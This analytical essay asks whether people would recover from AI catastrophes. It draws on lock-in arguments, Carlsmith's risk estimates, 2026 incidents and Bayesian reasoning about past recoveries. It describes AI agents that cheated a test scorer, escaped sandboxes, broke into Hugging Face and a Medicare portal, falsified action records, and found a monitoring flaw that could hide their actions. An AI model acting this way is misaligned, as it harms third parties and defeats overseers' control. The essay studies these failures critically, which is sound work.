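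The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) draws on this work in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He disputes the common assumption that only extinction has effects that last indefinitely, and thinks that events this century could fix which values guide the future. The mechanisms he considers include institutions run by AI, leaders who no longer age, and the settlement of space by whoever gets there first. On this view, values could become locked in without any dictator, for example through an early agreement that nobody can later reopen.

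The economy could recover fully under such a regime, as it could under the world dictatorship Caplan considered. But the regime's subjects would still be unable to replace their government and, if it ruled everywhere, would have no free country to turn to for help.

But an AI system may not interpret an instruction as its author intended, even if the instruction is preserved exactly. A regime that wants to lock in its values must first solve alignment well enough to trust its AI with the army. An AI that obeys nobody and a regime whose AI obeys it perfectly are therefore partly alternative dangers. Research that makes AI more reliably obedient reduces the first danger but could make the second easier to bring about. The argument also depends on one group or alliance becoming strong enough to face no serious rivals, and nobody has ever come close to having that kind of power over the whole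 world.

### Would people correct failures in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people would usually notice failures long before they could do permanent harm. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might take this literally and ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so they would never let one that lacked common sense run a power grid.

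An AI system might behave well only until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such deception is possible, but regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that defenders can examine the inside of a system, use other AI to detect deception, and strengthen the banks, laboratories and infrastructure that it would have to attack. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question.

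According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence than it used to be. However, models that misbehaved in laboratory tests usually failed in basic ways or were caught. The people doing the checking are fallible too. Participants in a 2,784-person experiment were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

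The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that slow adoption gives people time to learn from small failures. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disagrees. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it argues that advanced AI would not spread slowly and that controlling AI without aligning it would not be enough. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the narrower point that even if AI's early effects are gradual, that does not show later ones will be.

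In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers no protection against deliberate attackers, who don't have to persuade a cautious organisation to use their software. They put more weight on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When the first computer worms spread across the internet, they briefly overwhelmed defenders, and teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded with better software, automated testing and rewards for anyone who reported a flaw.

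That is a fair example of learning from a recoverable disaster, but the essay is about people misusing AI, and a computer worm does not adapt to the defences against it. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have invested too little in resilience. Their earlier essay left out military AI altogether, and acknowledged that one of its own recommendations, making powerful models widely available, could make it harder to contain an uncontrollable superintelligence, if such a thing is possible. (Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.)

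The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate how likely correction is. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he divided the danger into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
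| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The fifth step is the most relevant here, and its 40% probability implies that people would more likely than not stop the failure from becoming permanent, even after it had done a trillion dollars of damage. He expected early failures to frighten people into spending more on safety, restricting dangerous systems and using other AI for defence. He worried that they might fix the visible symptoms but not the cause, then build more capable systems under pressure from competitors.

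The total depends heavily on this step. If the chance that a failure becomes permanent were 10% instead of 40%, Carlsmith's original 5% would fall to about 1.3%. If it were 80%, the total would double to about 10%. Neither he nor anyone else had the data to calculate this chance.

### One attempt or many?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can't make a superintelligence safe by trial and error, because they will get only one real attempt at aligning it. Engineers can experiment on AI systems too weak to defeat humanity, but what they learn has to work the first time on a system that is strong enough to do so. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch.

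This argument is persuasive if capability jumps suddenly. In a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that if capability grows in small steps, each new system will resemble the one before, and what people have learned about the old one should mostly apply to the new. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that even gradual progress eventually produces a first system that could win. A system that expects to lose has a reason to behave well, and that reason disappears once it expects to win, however small the last step was.

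Gruetzemacher gives a reason to expect that AI systems would make more than one attempt to take power, and that the first serious one may fail. An AI system that knew its developers were about to replace it might act early, even with a poor chance of success. If people had already closed off the easiest routes to power, it would probably fail, and they would learn from the failure. This argument doesn't apply to a system that is willing to wait, or one that expects its successor to share its goals.

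Repeated chances to prevent a catastrophe also carry a risk, because people would have to succeed every time. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have enough access and ability that a single malfunction could cause a catastrophe. Years may pass without a problem, but every change in the systems or in how people use them brings another chance of such a malfunction.

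If the yearly chance of an irrecoverable failure stayed at 1%, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. If people learned enough from lesser failures to halve the yearly risk every decade, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be about 82%, and it would hardly fall further in later centuries.

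## Have the AI failures of 2026 been recovered from?

Several failures in 2026 give some evidence about how quickly people notice and correct a misbehaving AI system. The largest began at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, during a test of how well its newest models could break into software. The models worked as agents that could each use a computer and carry out a long task alone. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, environments it had tried to seal off from the internet and from each other. It also turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In July the agents got out of the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

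The agents were trying to cheat on the test. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI notes that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Agents given such tasks looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave each other messages on a shared service. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the unsolved 198.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for answers to their tasks, but the investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could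 fool it. Agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in to help the others.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team sees some of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | An alarm goes off; staff trace it to the test but let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over the shared service, and take it offline |
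| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the alarm with the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

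On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data. The alarm came on 19 July, and OpenAI began containment the next day, 12 days after the agents had got back onto the internet and 55 days after they had first reached it.

After the outage, OpenAI brought a rebuilt version of the shared service online early on 6 July, and agents found a new way through it less than 47 hours later. The model that led the attack had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available. According to OpenAI, training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication, which probably made the idea come up more readily in July. So the failure to correct the problem in May made the later one more likely.

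The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, gained administrator access to part of its systems, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt the systems that the agents had taken over. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the family of models behind the attack, except for a little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July.

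The main harm that nobody can undo is the copying of private data. A company can change a password, but it can't make copied files private again. Agents had also put some of the data on public pages, partly in encrypted form.

Most of this timeline relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover, agreed the list of questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs. They did confirm from the agents' records that access to Hugging Face ended on 13 July.

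### Breaches found in old records

An Australian case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next through documents the government released to parliament.

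OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old agent runs. It didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff read the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, and the public found out later that month.

Nobody contained the breach while it was happening, and the agent's run was presumably long over by August. The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records or kept its access, although the agent had retrieved non-public statistics and parts of the portal's program files. But 84 days passed between the breach and the email, in which anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that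 the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests, some as far back as April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

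The public therefore didn't learn of the first of these breaches for about three months. Anthropic may have found the breaches by checking its records after OpenAI's announcement. That announcement prompted a wave of similar admissions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

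OpenAI's own search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It has led the company to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that allegation yet.

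### Did the corrections last?

OpenAI has paused training twice since July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. The pause covered only the latest models OpenAI planned to release, and the company later pointed out that other research had continued. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. A few days later it published *Path to Astra*, which classed its new model Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance.

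The company also added monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that should alert staff within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

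On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused most work with its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It didn't announce this until 23 October.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they had used and found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors.

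Anthropic also cut back some of its work, saying in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Shelving a release protects the public from a model's behaviour in products, but not from damage done by models running inside the company. The model that led the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, and the agent in the Medicare case was also an internal one.

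Development soon picked up again. On 5 November OpenAI gave a few approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding security flaws and ways to exploit them. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

By contrast, the new safeguards have stayed in place and grown stricter. OpenAI now trains models in environments without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In July, OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down the last version of the model family. Four outside organisations, including METR, have also signed agreements to examine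 OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company.

### How serious were these incidents?

All of them are deviations, the lowest class on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, which ends at about $1.4 billion of damage.

Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. On Stix and colleagues' formula, a loss of $15 million scores 49. Bounded loss of control begins at 62, which corresponds to a loss of about $1.4 billion. The experts' estimate leaves out what Hugging Face and others spent, but even a loss ten times as large would score only about 56. The wider search of OpenAI's records costs more than $500,000 a day, but at $500,000 a day it would take nearly eight years to reach $1.4 billion. The costs to Medicare and to the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into are less clear,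 but nothing known about those breaches suggests damage on that scale.

The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to the next class because it was the hardest to stop. Agents got past one repair within two days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. But once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the test, delete the accounts and rebuild the machines. The September escape was easier to stop because it involved only one training run, which OpenAI could end.

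The Medicare breach shows a weakness in the scale. It counts as mild because it did little harm and was over by the time anyone noticed. But OpenAI took almost two months to notice, and a more harmful agent could have used that time.

Whether any of this was a loss of control depends on the definition, as it did with the deleted database of 2025. It arguably was under the EU code's definition, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents for several days in July. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a stricter definition, which was not met because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

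### Why were they contained?

On one reading, these failures went about as well as failures can. The victims lost some private data but kept their systems, and both companies published accounts that outsiders could learn from. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

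OpenAI also began to respond faster. In July it began containment 12 days after the agents returned to the internet, while in September it began its pause on the day of the escape. When agents hacked a New South Wales government system, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. It also says that if its new monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

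The models themselves show signs of improvement. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in fewer than 1% of cases in a test OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, compared with about 5% for its predecessor. But OpenAI worries that models may recognise such tests.

Even if only 1% of agents break the rules, that could be too many when a company runs agents in bulk. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the July test, and 1% of 20,000 would be 200. In July a single agent started the message board that most of the others used, and hundreds followed it.

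The other reading is that people contained these failures because of where the agents ran and what they were trying to do. The agents ran on the developers' own computers, which staff could switch off. By the morning of 12 July, many of the attacking agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended together. The attack then slowed, partly because the agents had found little that helped them fool the scorer. Hugging Face cut off access the next day, before OpenAI had connected its agents with the attack.

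The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Many looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained successful small-scale tests of this. But the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and they wrote down their plans in reasoning that staff could later read.

These systems were very good at breaking into computers. They went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several of its computing clusters in under 13 hours. But as far as the investigations show, they weren't trying to survive the test or keep power afterwards. A system that was trying to do so would have had at least twelve days on the internet before OpenAI stepped in.

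The late detection was not just bad luck, because OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July. In June, staff traced the alarm to the right test but decided that the test could continue. People had the evidence but did not see what it meant, which is harder to fix than a missing alarm. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

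The two readings rest mostly on the same facts. The damage was limited and developers have since improved their defences, so the first reading describes what happened fairly. The second better explains why the attack went no further, because the end of the agents' runs and Hugging Face's defences did more to stop it than OpenAI's oversight did.

The faster response in September doesn't show how well the new defences would work against a system that hid from people, since that depends on whether the monitors see what it does. In October METR and Redwood Research reported that their earlier trial review of OpenAI's internal systems had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected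 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

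## How much does past recovery tell us about AI?

Companies contained their AI failures in 2026, and industrial countries recovered from far worse disasters in the twentieth century. These cases are some evidence that people would also recover from a serious AI failure, but there are too few of them to support a confident forecast.

### Ten recoveries and no failures

Suppose a historian lists ten great disasters of the industrial age and finds that the affected society recovered every time. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century how to estimate a probability from a record like this. Let *p* be the unknown chance that a disaster is irrecoverable, and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The chance of ten recoveries in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, so the record favours low values of *p*. The average value of *p*, weighted in this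 way, is

∫*p*(1 − *p*)^10 d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^10 d*p* = (1/132) / (1/11) = 1/12,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The chance that the next disaster is irrecoverable is therefore about 8%. In general, *n* recoveries and no failures give 1/(*n* + 2).

The historian can also work out how high *p* could be before ten straight recoveries became a surprising run of luck. If "surprising" means less than a 5% chance, the limit is where (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so

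*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

Even if a quarter of such disasters were irrecoverable, ten recoveries in a row would still happen more than one time in twenty.

Both results depend on which cases the historian counts.

| Cases counted | Recoveries | Failures | Laplace's estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity after each world war | 2 | 0 | 25% | 78% |
| Ten disasters | 10 | 0 | 8% | 26% |
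| The 11 European economies that Harrison compared | 11 | 0 | 8% | 24% |
| Ten disasters, one of them now judged a failure | 9 | 1 | 17% | 39% |
| A hundred minor AI incidents | 100 | 0 | 1% | 3% |

Reclassifying a single case as a failure to recover doubles the estimated failure rate. A historian might reclassify East Germany, which rebuilt its output but never made up for what it lost through division. Another historian might count peoples instead of countries, which would add the Jewish communities of Poland and the Germans of Breslau to the list, and failures would no longer be rare.

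The 11 European economies also aren't independent cases, because they recovered from the same war and most could buy coal and machinery from the same undamaged United States. If they count as only one case, Laplace's estimate is 33% and the upper limit is 95%.

The last row has many cases, but they are all minor, so they are a poor basis for predicting what would happen after a catastrophe.

The 8% also depends heavily on Laplace's starting assumption. With no cases, the rule gives an irrecoverable disaster a 50% chance, which hardly anyone believes. Someone who started at 1%, and held that view as firmly as if they had applied Laplace's rule to 98 earlier recoveries, would move only to 0.9% after ten more. The 8% is therefore a poor forecast for AI or anything else, but the calculation does show that ten cases can rule out very little.

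### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

No list of past catastrophes can include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write the list. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the past look safer than it was. For example, nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, since the impact would have left nobody to look for it. They call the range of such undiscoverable events the anthropic shadow.

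The simplest model has one possible catastrophe, with a 50% chance of happening over some long period and a 10% chance that people survive it if it does. Out of 1,000 planets, the catastrophe would strike about 500, and people would survive on about 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. People who estimated the danger from the histories of inhabited planets would therefore put it at 9% instead of 50%, too low by a factor of 5.5.

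The factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on history deserve no confidence. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had already made a similar point about cosmic disasters. Observers will always find that their own species has survived so far, so Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a way to put an upper limit on the estimated risk without relying on that survival.

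The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the conclusion. He thinks people should go by the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether they could easily have had different evidence. On his account, long survival is a sign that deadly events are rare, but given that people have survived, the true rate of such events is probably higher than the rate in their records. He argues that these two effects cancel out, so the historical rate is a fair guide.

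Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where the catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, and 1,000 safe ones, where it has a 5% chance. People don't know which kind they live on.

| | Dangerous planets | Safe planets |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 500 | 950 |
| Catastrophe, people survived | 50 | 5 |
| Catastrophe, nobody survived | 450 | 45 |

People who find no catastrophe in their past are on one of the 1,450 planets in the first row. The chance that their planet is dangerous is 500/1,450, or 34%, down from 50%. The chance would be the same if everyone had survived every catastrophe, because the calculation doesn't use the last two rows.

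The answer changes if people take their own survival as given and consider only how often survivors have a clean record. Among planets that still have people, 91% of the dangerous ones (500/550) and 99% of the safe ones (950/955) have a clean record. These figures are so close that a clean record would lower the chance of being on a dangerous planet only from 50% to 48%.

The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Thomas seems right that they may, since fewer people survive on dangerous planets. A model of repeated disasters in *Anthropic Shadow* even supports him. If β is the chance that a disaster kills everyone, the probability of surviving *k* disasters includes the factor (1 − β)^*k*. If all values of β are equally likely at the start, surviving *k* disasters gives Laplace's estimate of 1/(*k* + 2) for the chance that the next one kills everyone.

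The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same objection using an imagined planet where the colour of the sky is connected to past catastrophes. People who see a blue sky may have had an unusual history, but the colour gives them no evidence about the danger beyond what is in their historical records.

For the world wars, the disagreement hardly matters. Ćirković and colleagues are mainly concerned with natural hazards that could have wiped out humanity or its ancestors. If *P* is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* the chance that people survive it, their factor is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*. A war fought with conventional weapons had practically no chance of killing everyone, so *Q* and the factor are both about 1. Even for a nuclear war with a 50% chance of happening and a 95% chance of leaving survivors, the factor is only 1.03.

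The anthropic shadow matters even less for disempowerment or a world dictatorship, because either would leave plenty of observers. If one had begun in 1950 and never ended, people today would be living under it. The fact that they aren't is ordinary evidence that needs no such correction, but it comes from a period when nobody had the means to rule the whole world permanently.

A more mundane selection effect probably distorts the record of recovery more. Economic historians need statistics, and they mostly organise them by countries that still exist. In Maddison's tables, for example, Germany appears as a country that recovered, but the society it lost east of the Oder has no separate row. Societies that disappeared are therefore less likely to count as failures, even though many of their people survived to describe what happened.

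### Is AI another industrial technology?

Even a long and unbiased list of past recoveries would be useful only if it included disasters comparable to an AI catastrophe. Statisticians call the set of past cases behind a forecast its reference class, and people disagree about which one AI belongs in.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for treating AI like earlier technologies, such as electricity and the internet, rather than as a separate species. Electricity had barely affected the productivity statistics nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, reorganise the work and train people differently. Failures also led to new rules. Automated trading probably contributed to the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and regulators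 responded with measures such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

If AI follows this pattern, the industrial record is the right one to use, but it is less comforting than it sounds. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a forum essay, argues that farming gave people worse health for about 10,000 years and that industry did more harm than good for about a century, before both made life better. Some of the essay's other examples come from ChatGPT's answer to what it admits was a leading question. A reader also objected that big cities had been deadly and child labour normal long before factories. But the exact dates don't affect the main point, which is that a society can recover from a technological upheaval long after everyone who suffered from it has died.

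The same essay raises the main alternative, comparing AI with the arrival of a smarter species. Other writers prefer a comparison with nuclear weapons. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) thinks AI resembles nuclear technology in its irreversible risks and the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects. He adds that AI spreads more easily than nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and complex facilities.

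Makrehchi also lists seven great shocks, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that societies have always absorbed such changes into new institutions. One is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Old World and the Americas after 1492. European states and markets absorbed it, but disease and conquest killed most of the inhabitants of the Americas. Bostrom uses the annihilation of several Native American nations as his example of a disaster that is terminal for a whole people. By that standard, Makrehchi's list includes a shock from which some societies did not recover.

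If AI could become a rival to humanity, the Aztecs' position when the Spanish arrived is a worrying precedent. It is a loose one, because people can train AI systems, test them beforehand and read records of their reasoning, if imperfectly, and the Aztecs could do none of this with Hernán Cortés. Steam engines are a loose precedent too, because they could not find their own way around a repair, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

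In *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel regards the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming as the closest parallels to AI, if AI eventually replaces human labour in most fields. But in an earlier talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), he warned against drawing too much from a comparison of size. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could have done little that would predictably affect the world today.

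He was also unsure that a war of medium size by historical standards would make much difference in the long run. He found few decisions that had stayed fixed for centuries, apart from some made by the major religions. He therefore thought that irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely any time soon, though he didn't consider any of his doubts decisive.

Garfinkel's doubts were reasonable in 2018, when, as he complained, very little published work explained how an AI catastrophe would happen. Carlsmith, Finnveden and others have since described how one might happen in much more detail. Garfinkel's evidence against lock-in also comes from regimes and creeds whose founders died, and Finnveden and his colleagues think AI could stop a founder's death from weakening a regime or creed.

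The choice of reference class can matter more than any calculation within it. Suppose someone gives an 80% weight to the industrial record, with Laplace's 8% risk, and a 20% weight to encounters with a stronger rival, half of which they guess were irrecoverable for the weaker side. The combined risk is

0.8 × 8.3% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 17%,

and 10 of those 17 percentage points come from the comparison they consider less likely. These weights are invented, but nobody has a way to measure the real ones. People also have reasons to prefer one comparison over another. A RAND report on the history of technology governance points out that people already use answers to the question "What is AI like?" to justify proposals for governing it.

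It would be better to compare the causes of recovery. If ten patients recovered from an infection after taking an antibiotic, a doctor can learn a good deal from them about an eleventh who can take the same drug, but much less about a patient whose infection resists it, even if the symptoms are identical. The recoveries after 1945 are likewise informative about an AI failure to the extent that it leaves in place what made those recoveries possible.

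How much we can learn from past recoveries depends on the kind of AI catastrophe. If an AI-assisted attack cut off a country's electricity for a month, it could kill many people, but most would survive and keep their skills, and other countries could send equipment. The German factories that stood idle in 1946 for lack of coal are a good precedent for this. That precedent is much less useful for an AI system entrenched in every country, because there would be neither peace nor outside help. We can learn almost nothing about gradual disempowerment from past recoveries of output, because output doesn't have to fall for that to happen.

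According to Ćirković and colleagues, searching for asteroids is now a more important way to judge the danger they pose than counting old craters. For AI, the equivalent would be to find out directly whether operators can shut down a system that resists, and whether hospitals and power companies can still work without it.

### Why irreversibility changes the decision

Two equally likely dangers can call for different policies if people can learn from one after it happens but not from the other. People learned to build safer boilers partly because some boilers exploded and engineers studied the wreckage. Learning this way is possible only if someone survives each failure and still has the power to change the design.

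Bostrom considers the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, to be the first existential risk that people created. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom argues that it was still a risk at the time, because people can only act on what they know. The scientists could not have settled the question by trial and error, so they had to rely on calculations and decide beforehand how sure of them they needed to be.

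The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 how to include irreversibility in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Their subject was developing land that could not be restored. If people expect to learn more about the consequences, then even for someone who is not averse to risk, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

Suppose a country can let an AI system run its power grid, ports and banks this decade, or wait until the next. Starting now brings a benefit of 10 this decade. By the next decade, everyone will know whether the system is trustworthy. There is an 80% chance that it is, in which case using it brings a benefit of 50. There is a 20% chance that it isn't, in which case using it causes a loss of 100.

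| Choice | This decade | Next decade if trustworthy | Next decade if not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, can remove it later | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Start now, can never remove it | 10 | 50 | −100 | 30 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

The country should start now if it can remove the system later, and otherwise wait. This is true even though a system it can't remove is no more likely to fail and would do no more damage in any year that it ran. A government that only compared starting now with never starting would miss the case for waiting, because starting now is still worth 30 and never starting is worth nothing.

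By waiting, the country gives up a certain benefit of 10 to avoid a 20% chance of losing 100. With these payoffs, waiting is better whenever the chance of failure is above 10%. Starting now would be better at Laplace's 8%, but waiting would be better at the 17% from the mixture of reference classes, so the uncertainty about the historical record is large enough to reverse the decision. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, waiting would be better at any risk above 0.1%, so both estimates would lead to the same choice.

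The example assumes the country learns something while it waits. If it learned nothing, it would face the same gamble ten years later, with an expected value of 20 (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100), and starting now would be better. A delay is therefore worth more if people use it for research, or for trials in which they can still disconnect the system.

Precaution can also cause irreversible harm. If AI would have helped find a cure for a disease, a delay causes deaths that no later discovery can reverse. In the example, if waiting caused a permanent loss of 15, its expected total would fall to 25, and starting now would again be the better choice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures to prevent a loss of control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they add that restrictions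 based on anticipated harm need stronger justification than those based on harm that has already occurred, especially if investing in resilience could reduce the same danger with fewer restrictions.

Their objection is strongest against measures that people could not later undo. A world authority strong enough to stop anyone from building advanced AI might be very hard to remove, and Caplan thought a single world government would greatly increase the risk of lasting totalitarian rule. A temporary pause may lead to irreversible deaths, but people can end the pause itself when they learn more, as OpenAI did after 11 days in 2026.
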